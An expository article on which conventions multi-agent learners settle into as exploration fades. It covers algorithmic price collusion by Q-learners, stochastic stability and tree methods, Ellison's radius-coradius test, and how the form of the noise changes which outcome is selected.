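# Which conventions multi-agent learners settle into as exploration fades: collusion, safety and the limits of stochastic stability

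## Learning agents, exploration and conventions: the background

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that improve their behaviour by trial and error while other programs do the same. Each program keeps updating its estimates of what its actions earn. It mostly takes the action with the best estimate but occasionally tries another. Learners that meet repeatedly often settle into a convention, a pattern of play that persists because no agent's ordinary learning leads it to change its behaviour, given what it has learned and how the others behave. Many settings allow several conventions, some far better than others for the learners or for the people affected. Which one lasts depends largely on exploratory moves, which are actions that an agent does not currently rate best but takes by chance or to gather information.

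Pricing is the most closely studied case. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes two firms, such as booksellers, that sell identical goods online. Each manager, unaware of the other's decision, hands pricing over to a learning program. Profits dip slightly at first, but then prices and profits rise. Both managers keep the software, though neither understands the pricing rule it has found. Even if there were only two prices, low and high, the programs could settle on either, and nobody has told them which to choose.

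### Games with one stable outcome and games with two

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Competitive pricing fits the definition because each firm's price maximises its profit given what its rivals charge. But the firms would all earn more if they raised prices together.

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game with this feature. Two players each cooperate or defect, which for sellers means charging the high or the low price. Both get R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T (the temptation), and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The ranking T > R > P > S defines the game. The stag hunt ranks the same four payoffs differently. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can gather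 food alone, so R > T ≥ P > S.

| Own choice | Other's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (high price; hunt) | Cooperate | R = 3 | R = 4 |
| Defect (low price; gather) | Cooperate | T = 4 | T = 3 |
| Defect | Defect | P = 1 | P = 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S = 0 | S = 0 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a firm earns more by setting the low price whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival prices high, 1 rather than 0 if it prices low). The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both firms to price low, which earns each of them 1, although each would earn 3 if both priced high. In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt and also for both to gather. Hunting together pays the most, but hunting is a player's better choice only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to hunt. Gathering is the best reply to a wider range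 of beliefs about the other player, which makes it the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Repetition can turn the first game into something like the second. Harrington gives a rule for a seller with memory, which is to start with the high price, keep it as long as everyone has charged it, and charge the low price for ever once anyone has undercut. Suppose the discount factor δ, the weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's, is 0.9. Two sellers who both follow the rule earn 3 in every period, worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 each. A seller who always charges the low price against a rule-follower earns 4 once and 1 in every later period, worth 13, and the rule-follower gets 9. Two sellers who always charge the low price get 10 each. If these are the only two strategies, the payoffs of 30, 13, 10 and 9 are ranked as in a stag hunt, and charging the high price can be a Nash equilibrium because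 the sellers remember past prices.

### How a Q-learner updates and explores

Most of the research on this question uses Q-learning, a method that Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in a stable environment. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, chose it for their simulated markets partly because a few parameters with a clear economic meaning describe it completely. The program stores a table of Q-values. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the discounted payoff from action a in situation s. Suppose it takes action a in situation s, earns r and arrives in situation s′. It then revises that one entry and leaves the rest alone:

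new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + δ × the highest Q-value in s′)

Each update closes a fraction α, the learning rate, of the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence. The designer decides what counts as a situation. A memoryless learner has only one situation, and so one Q-value per price. Calvano and colleagues let their programs condition on the two prices of the previous period. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 situations and 3,375 Q-values. A program revises only one Q-value per period, so learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods.

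A worked update shows how slowly the evidence can arrive. Take two memoryless programs in the prisoner's dilemma above, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. Both have charged the high price for so long that its Q-value has settled at 30. The Q-value of the low price, a leftover from early experience, stands at 12. One program now happens to try the low price and earns 4. Its estimate becomes

0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 30) = 10.8 + 3.1 = 13.9

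Undercutting was worth 31 in this trial, more than the 30 that the high price brings. But one trial moves the program's estimate for the low price only a tenth of the way to 31, and the program returns to the high price in the next period. As long as the rival keeps its own price high, it takes 28 such trials for the low price to have the higher estimate.

How often such trials occur depends on the exploration rule. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the program plays the action rated best, except that with probability ε (the exploration rate) it draws an action uniformly at random. With m actions and no ties:

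probability of the best-rated action = 1 − ε + ε/m

probability of each other action = ε/m

With two prices and ε = 0.1, the program tries the worse-rated price in 5% of periods, however bad its rating. Boltzmann exploration takes the ratings into account:

probability of action a = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / (sum of exp(Q(s, b)/τ) over all actions b)

Here τ is a positive number called the temperature, and lower temperatures mean less exploration. An action's probability falls exponentially as its rating drops further below the best action's. With the ratings of 30 and 13.9 from the example, a temperature of 5 gives the low price a probability of about 3.8%. Halving the temperature lowers that probability to about 0.16%, whereas halving ε in the other rule would only halve it.

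A single Q-learner in a stationary environment converges to the best policy if it explores enough. Calvano and colleagues point out that there is no such general guarantee for several Q-learners, because each one's environment contains others that are still changing. Researchers therefore either run the learners and observe the result, or analyze the whole group as one random process.

### The learners as a Markov chain

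A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Two memoryless Q-learners with fixed settings form a Markov chain if the state includes both learners' Q-values, since nothing else from the past affects what they do next. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, set up the problem this way. They place the Q-values on a fine grid because computers store numbers to finite precision, which makes the number of states finite. If the learners remember the last round, the state must also include that round's actions.

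Without exploration, some states become absorbing, which means the learners never leave them once they reach them. The two programs in the example started in such a state. Both charged the high price, the estimate of 30 matched what that price was earning, and nothing prompted either program to revise its estimate of 12. Xu and Zhao study a family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition in which the cheaper seller takes the whole market. They prove that without exploration the learners always end up in an absorbing state, and that any price in the game can be the one that both keep charging.

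The price does not identify the state, though. After the trial of the low price, the rival's own estimate falls slightly because of the lost sale and then recovers, and the pair returns to the high price. It is now in a different absorbing state, with an estimate of 13.9 instead of 12, so the convention is slightly weaker even though the price is the same as before.

A chain is irreducible if it can eventually get from any state to any other. An irreducible chain with finitely many states has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time it spends in each state, whatever the starting point. Suppose a market switches between a high-price and a low-price convention. In each period, it leaves the high price with probability 1/100 and the low price with probability 1/1,000. Spells at the high price then last 100 periods on average and spells at the low price 1,000,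 so the market spends one-eleventh of its time at the high price.

Exploration at a constant rate does not automatically make Q-learners irreducible. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study prisoner's dilemma players who remember one round, and note that there may be regions of Q-values to which the learners can never return. A finite chain has a single stationary distribution under the weaker condition that every path eventually leads into the same closed set of states. Xu and Zhao establish uniqueness for their memoryless learners. Meylahn and Schäfer have a partial result for their learners, whose Q-values vary continuously. They prove that for small enough learning rates, all pairs of strategies that are each a best reply to something belong to one recurrent set, a set to which the process keeps returning. They conjecture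 that the shares of time then settle down.

### Two meanings of "exploration vanishes"

In the *constant-rate limit*, the analyst holds ε fixed, works out the stationary distribution, and then lets ε go to zero. This gives the learners unlimited time at each rate, however small. The stochastically stable states are those whose share of time stays above zero in this limit.

Under a *declining schedule*, the exploration rate falls while the learners are playing, and the analyst looks at where a single run settles. Calvano and colleagues set the rate in period t to exp(−βt). With β = 0.000004, the value they examine most closely, the rate is about 67% after 100,000 periods, just under 2% after a million and about 0.03% after two million. Even if a run never ended, each program would make only about 250,000 random draws in total. They count a run as finished once neither program's preferred price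 in any situation has changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all of their runs meet this criterion, in practice only when exploration has almost ended.

The two procedures can produce opposite results for the same game and the same update rule. For Xu and Zhao's memoryless learners, only the low-price equilibrium remains in the constant-rate limit, but a run whose exploration dies out can get stuck at a high price. A statement that learners "converge to collusion as exploration vanishes" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the procedure.

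Meylahn and Schäfer expect deployed programs to follow neither. Demand shifts, rivals change, and a seller whose software has stopped exploring cannot adapt, so exploration probably continues at some positive rate. They therefore measure occupation time, the fraction of periods that learners spend in a given pattern of play. Occupation time is also more directly related to the harm to buyers, which depends on how long a high price lasts as well as how high it is.

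### Three senses of collusion

Economists call prices supra-competitive when they exceed those of the one-shot competitive equilibrium. Whether sellers who charge such prices are colluding depends on which of three definitions of collusion one uses.

Competition law defines collusion mainly by *explicit agreement*. Courts read Section 1 of the US Sherman Act as a ban on agreements to limit competition, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly covers both agreements and concerted practices. American courts have looked for a "meeting of minds", and Harrington observes that successful plaintiffs have almost always had evidence that the firms communicated. Two managers who separately install pricing software have not communicated, and Harrington concluded that collusion by autonomous programs was lawful under the doctrine of the time. However, *Artificial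 Collusion*, a sceptical analysis of the pricing simulations, notes that the simulated competitors are committed to using the same algorithm with the same settings, starting at the same moment. It argues that real firms might need a cartel agreement to synchronise that closely.

Economists mostly use "collusion" to mean a *reward-and-punishment strategy*. Harrington defines it as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. The rule described earlier is an example. Permanent undercutting is worth 13 to a seller facing this rule and compliance is worth 30, so a seller who understands the situation perfectly still charges the high price.

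High prices can also persist only because the learners have stopped exploring. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this spurious collusion and reserve "genuine" for collusion that rests on retaliation. The memoryless pair in the worked example is a spurious case, since the programs have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. Memoryless learners cannot retaliate, so any supra-competitive price they sustain must be spurious. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes one mechanism from earlier work, "spontaneous coupling", in which two learners that rarely explore make correlated errors in their estimates and repeatedly cycle back through high prices together.

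Genuine collusion is hard to distinguish from spurious collusion when learners have memory. The standard test is to force one program to cut its price for a single period and observe how its rival responds. In the 2020 experiments, the rival cut its price too, and both prices then rose gradually back, which Calvano and colleagues interpreted as punishment followed by forgiveness. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and found the same pattern. They also forced one program to *raise* its price, and in 960 pairs the rival's price fell just as it does after a cut. This result alone is weak evidence against genuine collusion, because a valid punishment rule may react to any departure. Their incentive test provides stronger evidence. The one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible deviation,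 computed exactly against each partner's frozen strategy, raised profit by 17.5% on average. This suggests that the programs keep prices high because they never try the profitable deviation.

Calvano and colleagues had also looked for missed profits and found very few. At their main settings, both programs played a best reply to each other in about half of the runs, and the average loss from not playing one was 0.2%. Training may explain some of the difference between the two findings, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after a fixed two million steps and reset play every 10,000, and only five additional pairs followed the original stopping rule.

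## How the cheapest transitions determine the long-run outcome

How much time learners spend in each convention depends on how likely they are to leave it, and nobody knows those probabilities in advance. Stochastic stability offers a way to compare them by counting how many exploratory moves each change of convention needs. When exploration is rare enough, these counts usually determine which convention learners spend nearly all their time in.

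### A stag hunt with 20 agents

Suppose 20 agents each choose Stag or Hare in every period. Hare always yields 2.5. Stag yields 4 times the share of the population playing Stag, so it yields 4 if everyone plays it and very little if few do. Each agent picks whichever action yields more against the previous period's play.

If k agents played Stag last period, Stag is the better choice when 4 × k/20 > 2.5, which means k > 12.5. The tipping point therefore lies between 12 and 13:

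| Agents playing Stag last period | Stag pays | Hare pays | Next period, without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.5 | all Stag |
| 13 | 2.6 | 2.5 | all Stag |
| 12 | 2.4 | 2.5 | all Hare |
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | all Hare |

Without exploration there are two absorbing states, all-Stag and all-Hare, and the population reaches one of them within a period from any starting point. Leaving all-Stag takes 8 exploratory moves in the same period, because 8 agents must try Hare to bring the number of Stag players down to 12. If only 7 do so, 13 Stag players remain and everyone is back at Stag one period later. Leaving all-Hare takes 13 exploratory moves. (The counts are still 8 and 13 if each agent leaves its own choice out of the share it responds to.)

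Now let the agents explore epsilon-greedily and independently. With two actions, each agent picks the one it does not rate best with probability ε/2. For small ε, the probabilities per period are roughly:

leaving all-Stag ≈ 125,970 × (ε/2)^8

leaving all-Hare ≈ 77,520 × (ε/2)^13

The large numbers are how many ways there are to choose 8 or 13 agents out of 20. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the approximate share of time the population spends at Stag, which is about 0.6 × (ε/2)^5. At ε = 0.1 the exact share is about one period in four million, and once ε is small, halving ε divides the share by about 32. All-Hare is therefore the stochastically stable state, even though each agent earns 2.5 there and would earn 4 at all-Stag. A population that starts at all-Stag may still stay there for a very long time.

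The tipping point determines the long-run outcome, and the gain from cooperating matters only because it moves that point. If Hare's payoff is 1.9, the tipping point falls between 9 and 10. Leaving all-Stag then takes 11 exploratory moves and leaving all-Hare takes 10, so the better outcome, all-Stag, is now the stable one. In a large population playing this game, Stag prevails in the long run only if hunting stag together gives more than twice the payoff of Hare.

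### From two conventions to many

With more than two conventions, a population can move between them by several routes, and the analyst has to track every route. The procedure has four steps.

1. Switch exploration off and list the absorbing states. If the learners can get caught in a repeating cycle, the whole cycle counts as one entry on the list.
2. For each ordered pair of entries, find the cost of the cheapest route from the first to the second. Any step that ordinary learning takes by itself is free.
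3. Choose one entry as the root. Draw one arrow out of every other entry so that following the arrows from anywhere leads to the root. This is a tree, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its arrows. The cost of the cheapest such tree is the root's *stochastic potential*. Repeat for every entry.
4. The entries with the lowest stochastic potential are stochastically stable.

Under uniform exploration, the cost of a transition is the number of exploratory moves it requires. More generally, if the probability of a transition behaves like a constant times ε^c, its cost is the exponent c. *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2021) equivalently defines cost as the limit of −β × log(transition probability) as the exploration parameter β goes to zero. Setting β = −1/log ε gives the exponent c. An impossible transition has infinite cost. This definition also covers Boltzmann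 exploration, where the cost of a move depends on how poorly the agent rates it.

Three invented conventions, A, B and C, show why the trees are necessary. The table gives the cost of each transition.

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 5 |
| B | 7 | – | 1 |
| C | 7 | 2 | – |

Each convention is the root of three possible trees. The tree into A that needs the fewest exploratory moves goes from B to C and from C to A, and takes 1 + 7 = 8. The minimum is 5 + 2 = 7 for B and 5 + 1 = 6 for C. C is therefore stochastically stable, even though agents can leave it with two exploratory moves and need five to leave A. Agents who leave C nearly always end up in B, and a single move brings them back. Getting from this pair of conventions to A takes seven moves, while getting from A to the pair takes five. With two conventions, the one that is harder to leave is always stochastically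 stable, but with three or more this can fail.

Q-learners can have a very large number of absorbing states. Dolgopolov studies two memoryless learners who play a prisoner's dilemma and update their estimates towards the current payoff alone. In his model, a state is absorbing exactly when each learner's estimate for the action it plays equals that action's current payoff and exceeds its estimate for the other action. Each possible value of the lower estimate gives a separate absorbing state, and each state needs an arrow in the tree.

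Checking every tree quickly becomes impractical, since n states have n^(n−2) trees for each root, which is 3 trees for three states but 100 million for ten. Dolgopolov narrows the search to a few trees by showing that a chain of cheapest available transitions leads from every absorbing state to one "central" state. It follows that, in a cheapest tree, only states on the route from the central state to the root can have an arrow that costs more than their cheapest one. If any other state had such an arrow, replacing it with the cheapest would produce a cheaper tree.

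### Why the lowest power of epsilon wins

The procedure works because of an exact result, the Markov chain tree formula. Take an irreducible chain with finitely many states. For every tree rooted at state x, multiply together the transition probabilities along its arrows. Then add up these products over all the trees rooted at x, and call the sum W(x). The long-run share of time in x is

share of x = W(x) / (sum of W over all states)

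The earlier market that switches between a high and a low price has one tree per state. W(high) is the probability of moving from low to high, 1/1,000, and W(low) is the probability of moving from high to low, 1/100. The formula gives the high price a share of 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or one-eleventh, as before.

The formula holds in general because it balances the flow into and out of each state, as a stationary distribution must. Suppose the shares are proportional to W. The flow out of x then adds up the products for all trees rooted at x, each with an extra arrow from x to some other state. The flow into x adds up the products for trees rooted at each other state y, each with an extra arrow from y to x. In both cases the extra arrow closes a loop through x, and both sums run over the same diagrams, namely all those in which every state has one outgoing arrow and the only loop passes through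 x. The two flows are therefore equal. An irreducible finite chain has only one stationary distribution, so its shares must be proportional to W.

If each transition probability behaves like a constant times ε^c, where c is the transition's cost, the product for a tree behaves like a constant times ε raised to the tree's total cost. When ε is tiny, the term with the lowest power dominates the sum W(x), which therefore shrinks like ε raised to the stochastic potential of x. States that are not absorbing can be left out of the calculation because ordinary learning carries them to an absorbing state at zero cost.

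If every transition probability in the three-convention example equals exactly ε^c and ε = 0.01, the learners spend about 99% of the time in C, 1% in B and 0.005% in A. As ε falls further, the shares of B and A go to zero. If two states tie for the lowest potential, both keep a positive share in the limit, and the sizes of those shares depend only on the constants multiplying the powers of ε.

### Where the method came from, and the risk-dominance result

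The mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell developed the underlying theory for physical systems under small random perturbations. If such a system has several resting points, it spends almost all of its time near the ones that minimise a certain potential. The most likely paths between the resting points determine that potential.

Foster and Young (1990) brought the idea into game theory in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. Biologists already had the evolutionarily stable strategy, which, once common, resists invasion by a small group playing something else. Foster and Young objected that this concept does not capture long-run stability in a system subject to random effects. In the 20-agent hunt, all-Stag and all-Hare can each recover from seven deviators, so both look stable against a single small disturbance. The difference between them shows up only when disturbances keep coming and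 a large one eventually occurs by chance.

Two papers in the same issue of *Econometrica* turned this into a prediction about coordination games. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) model a finite population in which more successful strategies spread while mutations occur in every period. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) models different players meeting over time, each of whom knows only part of what earlier players did, chooses a best reply to that and occasionally makes a mistake. Young also proved the general theorem on perturbed Markov processes behind the four-step procedure. The two models describe learning differently, but both select the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-action coordination games.

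In the stag hunt, let p be the share of Stag players at which an agent is indifferent between the two actions. In a population of N, leaving all-Hare takes about pN exploratory moves and leaving all-Stag takes about (1 − p)N. All-Hare is therefore harder to leave when p is above one-half, which is also when Hare is the best reply to the wider range of beliefs about the share of Stag players. In the example, p is 62.5%.

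This result requires a population large enough that rounding doesn't matter. With only three agents and p at 52%, for example, each transition takes two moves, so both conventions are stochastically stable. Exploratory moves must also be about equally likely in every state; otherwise, the prediction can change.

*Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) sets out further requirements of Young's model. Each player's sample must be small relative to the record of past play, and every combination of mistakes must be possible. The game must also be weakly acyclic, which means that from any combination of actions, some sequence of best replies by one player at a time ends in an equilibrium where nobody randomises. Two-action coordination games are weakly acyclic. With three or more actions, an equilibrium that is risk-dominant against every alternative may not exist, and then the analyst has to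 work out the trees.

*Coalitional stochastic stability* also argues that the method can give unrealistic results when players may act as a coalition. The stag hunt is an obvious candidate, because thirteen agents who agreed to hunt together would each earn 2.6 instead of 2.5. The figure of 13 assumes that thirteen agents stray independently in the same period, so it greatly overstates the difficulty of the change if they can talk to each other.

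Human societies provide some evidence on how conventions change, though less on which ones prevail. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) reviews cases from duelling to farm contracts and finds long periods of stability broken by sudden shifts. Foot binding, for example, was the norm in China for centuries and then disappeared almost entirely within a generation. The stag hunt shows the same pattern, since seven explorers change nothing and an eighth makes the whole population switch. But any model with a tipping point would produce that pattern, whichever convention it favours in the long run. Young notes that little research has connected the theory to empirical examples.

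### Ellison's radius and coradius

Researchers can often avoid using the trees. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) gives a test that compares how hard a convention is to leave with how hard it is to reach. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of states from which ordinary learning is certain to lead to it. Its *radius* is the cost of the cheapest path out of that basin. Its *coradius* is the cost of the cheapest path to the convention from the state where that cost is highest. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is the only stochastically stable one, and the expected wait to reach it is at most of the order of ε^(−coradius).

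In the 20-agent hunt, the basin of all-Hare contains every state with 12 or fewer Stag players. Its radius of 13 exceeds its coradius of 8, so all-Hare passes the radius-coradius test.

The test works because any tree rooted elsewhere can be turned into a tree that is rooted at the passing convention and has lower total resistance. Adding the lowest-resistance path from the old root to the convention raises the total by at most the coradius. Deleting the convention's own outgoing arrow then makes it the root and lowers the total by at least the radius. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the total falls, so no other root can have the lowest potential.

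This argument also explains Ellison's improvement to the test. If the added path passes through other conventions, each of them now has two outgoing arrows. Removing the old arrow lowers the total cost by at least that convention's radius. Subtracting these radii from the cost of the path gives the *modified coradius*, and the convention being tested passes if its radius exceeds this smaller number.

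The improvement matters when change can happen in stages. Imagine four conventions in a row, with two exploratory moves needed for each step up and three for each step down. Going from the first to the fourth takes six moves, and the fourth has a radius of 3, so it fails the original test. But the second and third conventions each have a radius of 2, which brings the modified coradius down to 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, and the fourth passes. The expected wait is then of the order of ε^(−2) instead of ε^(−6), because the population never needs six exploratory moves at once. It can stay at each intermediate convention until the next two moves coincide.

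A convention can fail Ellison's test and still be stochastically stable. Convention C is stable, but it fails because its radius of 2 is smaller than its coradius of 5, and it also fails the modified test. Treated as a single group, B and C have a radius of 7 and a coradius of 5, so the group passes. This shows that the stable state is B or C, but the trees are needed to show that it is C. *A 'Dual'-Improved Shortcut to the Long Run* explains why Ellison's test does not always apply and derives a necessary and sufficient condition using the theory of optimal branchings, which is the study of cheapest trees.

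### What the method assumes

The calculation depends on a fixed, finite Markov chain. Payoffs, learning rules, the set of agents and the exploration rate must all stay the same for as long as the chain takes to approach its stationary distribution. Researchers usually make the chain finite by rounding. Dolgopolov places Q-values on a fine grid, as Xu and Zhao do. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) does much the same with beliefs. Its learners hold beliefs about one another's strategies, periodically test them against observed play, and draw new ones after a failed test or when they explore.

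A fixed learning rule also means that no agent explores in order to steer the others. Young defends this assumption in his 2015 review for large populations, where one person can rarely change events within a reasonable time, but he notes that in a small, close-knit group one member may be able to move everyone to a new norm. His defense may therefore not cover a market with only two sellers.

The chain must also be irreducible, or at least have a single stationary distribution. Otherwise the starting point can decide the outcome at every exploration rate, and comparing transition costs will not settle it. Researchers often design their models to guarantee this property. Yang and Wu require that whenever a learner draws a new belief, every possible belief has at least a fixed positive probability. Dolgopolov restricts the initial Q-values to the range of payoffs in the game, because learners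 who start outside that range can enter it but never return.

Finally, the probability of every transition that needs exploration must shrink like a fixed power of the noise ε. Agents can explore at different rates. If one agent's exploration rate is the square of everyone else's, each of its exploratory moves has cost 2 instead of 1, and the tree calculation still applies. In Yang and Wu's model, a learner with expected utility U explores with probability ξ^f(U), where ξ is the noise parameter and f is an increasing function, so the cost is f(U). A move whose probability falls like exp(−1/ε) has no finite cost, because that probability vanishes faster than any power of ε. If a transition's exponent keeps fluctuating as ε falls, its cost is undefined, and the stationary distribution may not converge.

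## Why the form of the noise changes the prediction

The agents in the stag hunt explored at the same rate in every period, whichever convention they were in. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that changing this assumption can change the prediction. In their example, two agents who both choose action 1 get 8 each, and two who both choose action 2 get 6 each. If they choose differently, the one playing action 1 gets nothing and the other gets 4. Action 2 is risk-dominant, so uniform exploration selects it. But agents at action 1 already earn the highest possible payoff and have little reason to experiment, whereas agents at action 2 might experiment in the hope of reaching 8. Suppose the exploration rate is ε when the population is on action 2's side of the tipping point and ε^x when it is on action 1's side. In a large population, any x above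 about 1.5 makes action 1 stochastically stable.

The same reversal happens in the 20-agent stag hunt, which is in effect a two-state chain. If each of the 8 exploratory moves needed to leave all-Stag has probability of order ε^x, leaving all-Stag has probability of order ε^(8x). Leaving all-Hare has probability of order ε^13, so all-Stag becomes stable when 8x exceeds 13, or x exceeds 1.625. The table shows the share of time at Stag for several pairs of exploration rates.

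| Rate on the Hare side | Rate on the Stag side | Share of time at Stag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | one period in 4 million |
| 10% | 1% | 94% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Exploration rates of 10% at Hare and 1% at Stag fit two different rules. Agents at Stag might explore at a tenth of the Hare rate, or at the square of it. Observations at these rates alone cannot show which rule the agents follow. But if the Hare rate falls tenfold, to 1%, the first rule leads to the third row of the table and the second rule to the fourth.

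Bergin and Lipman point out that the standard method still works when every state's rate is a fixed multiple of one common rate. The resistances of the transitions are then unchanged, and so is the set of stochastically stable states. The prediction can change only when rates vanish at different speeds.

### The theorem and its proof

Bergin and Lipman's theorem covers any learning process with finitely many states. Each state has its own exploration rate, and a rule turns the list of rates into transition probabilities. The rule must meet three conditions:

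- The probabilities vary continuously with the rates and, when all rates are zero, equal those of the process without exploration.
- When all rates are positive, the process can eventually get from any state to any other.
- A state's rate affects only the moves out of that state.

Under these conditions, every stationary distribution of the process without exploration is the limit of stationary distributions under some sequence of positive exploration rates that goes to zero. Without exploration, any division of time among the absorbing states is stationary, including spending all of it in one state. An analyst who can choose the rates freely can therefore get any absorbing state selected, and vanishing exploration rules out only the states that learning would leave without it.

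With two absorbing states, A and B, the idea of the proof is to split a small, fixed total amount of exploration between them and vary the split. If A gets all of it, the process can leave A but never B, so it ends up spending all its time in B, and if B gets all of it, the process ends up in A. The long-run shares of time change continuously with the split, so every division of time between A and B occurs at some split. The same argument can then be repeated with a smaller total.

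With three absorbing states, the possible splits form a triangle, and so do the possible divisions of time. Every division inside the triangle comes from some split. To see why, consider first a split on the edge, where at least one state has no exploration. The process eventually gets stuck in such a state, so the states that do have exploration get no time, and the split is not mapped to itself. If the map from splits to divisions missed some point inside the triangle, every division could be pushed outward from that point to the edge, without moving those already on the edge. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the combined map would have a fixed point. It would have to lie on the edge, but no edge point is mapped to itself. The same argument works for any number of absorbing states.

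### Log-linear learning in potential games

Boltzmann exploration restricts the noise by tying it to payoffs. *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (Blume, 1993) studies agents who explore this way and revise their actions one at a time, a procedure now called log-linear learning. These agents know each action's payoff against the others' current actions, whereas Q-learners have to estimate it. In a class of games called potential games, there is an exact formula for the long-run outcome.

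A potential game has a single function Φ, the potential, that captures every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its action and the others do not, the change in that agent's payoff equals the change in Φ. The two-player stag hunt, with its payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, has this potential:

| | Other hunts | Other gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 1 | 0 |
| Gather | 0 | 2 |

Against a hunter, switching from gathering to hunting raises an agent's payoff from 3 to 4 and Φ from 0 to 1. Against a gatherer, switching from hunting to gathering raises both the payoff and Φ from 0 to 2.

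In each period of log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent picks an action with Boltzmann probabilities at temperature τ. The long-run share of time at a combination of actions a is then

share of a = exp(Φ(a)/τ) / (sum of exp(Φ(b)/τ) over all combinations b)

To see why, start with both agents hunting. The probabilities that agent 1 switches to gathering and that it switches back are

leaving = ½ × exp(3/τ) / (exp(4/τ) + exp(3/τ))

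returning = ½ × exp(4/τ) / (exp(4/τ) + exp(3/τ))

Returning is exp(1/τ) times as likely as leaving. But according to the formula, the agents spend exp(1/τ) times as much time hunting together as with only agent 1 gathering, so the flows in the two directions are equal. The same is true of any two combinations that differ in one agent's action, because the difference in that agent's payoff equals the difference in Φ. Since only one agent moves at a time, there are no other flows, so the shares are stationary.

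At τ = 0.5, the pair gathers together 85% of the time, hunts together 12% and miscoordinates 3%. At τ = 0.2, it gathers together more than 99% of the time, and that share approaches 100% as τ goes to zero. Epsilon-greedy exploration gives a different limit if the same two agents revise one at a time. A single exploratory move can break either convention, and both moves are equally likely, so in the limit the pair spends half its time hunting and half gathering.

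The equilibrium that maximizes the potential Φ need not be good for the agents. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, call it the efficient equilibrium. That name is accurate when welfare rises with Φ, as it does if all agents have the same payoff. But in the stag hunt, the potential is highest at the worse of the two equilibria, and in the prisoner's dilemma, which is also a potential game, it is highest when both players defect.

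Lower temperatures also make learning take longer to reach its long-run behavior. Maddux and colleagues prove a bound on the time log-linear learning needs to get close to the maximum potential in expectation. With Φ scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound grows roughly like exp(4/τ), so lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies it by nearly 500 million. In general potential games, the bound also grows exponentially with the number of agents. They consider this exponential growth unavoidable because finding the maximum is computationally hard.

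### Agents that revise at the same time

The formula depends on agents taking turns. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) compares this with a procedure in which every agent revises in every period. If both agents in the stag hunt do so at τ = 0.5, they hunt together only 2% of the time instead of 12%, and they miscoordinate 23% of the time instead of 3%. Each responds to what the other did last period, so when their actions differ, they often swap actions and still fail to match. Yet each agent hunts in 13% of periods under either procedure. Auletta and colleagues prove that in every two-player potential game, the expected number of agents playing each action is the same under both.

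Gathering remains the stochastically stable outcome of this stag hunt when both agents revise at the same time. *Robust stochastic stability* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2015) shows that, in symmetric two-action games where an action becomes more attractive as more agents choose it, the outcome that maximizes the potential is stochastically stable no matter which agents revise at each step.

The result does not extend to all potential games. *The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) extends the tree method to any pattern of revision. Under Boltzmann choice, the method measures a move by the payoff an agent gives up by not choosing its best reply, and a joint move by the sum of these losses. Each agent evaluates its own move as if the others will keep their current actions, so the measured loss can be zero even when the joint move is harmful.

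In one simple game, two agents each get 1 unless both choose B, in which case each gets 0. If both start at A, either can switch to B without loss as long as the other stays. If both switch in the same period, they reach the worst outcome, although each switch was a best response to the other's current choice. This outcome is therefore stochastically stable whenever both agents can revise at once, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. When agents take turns, the share of time they spend there goes to zero as the noise fades. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, use this example to correct their 2010 paper, which claimed convergence to equilibrium for too wide a class of games.

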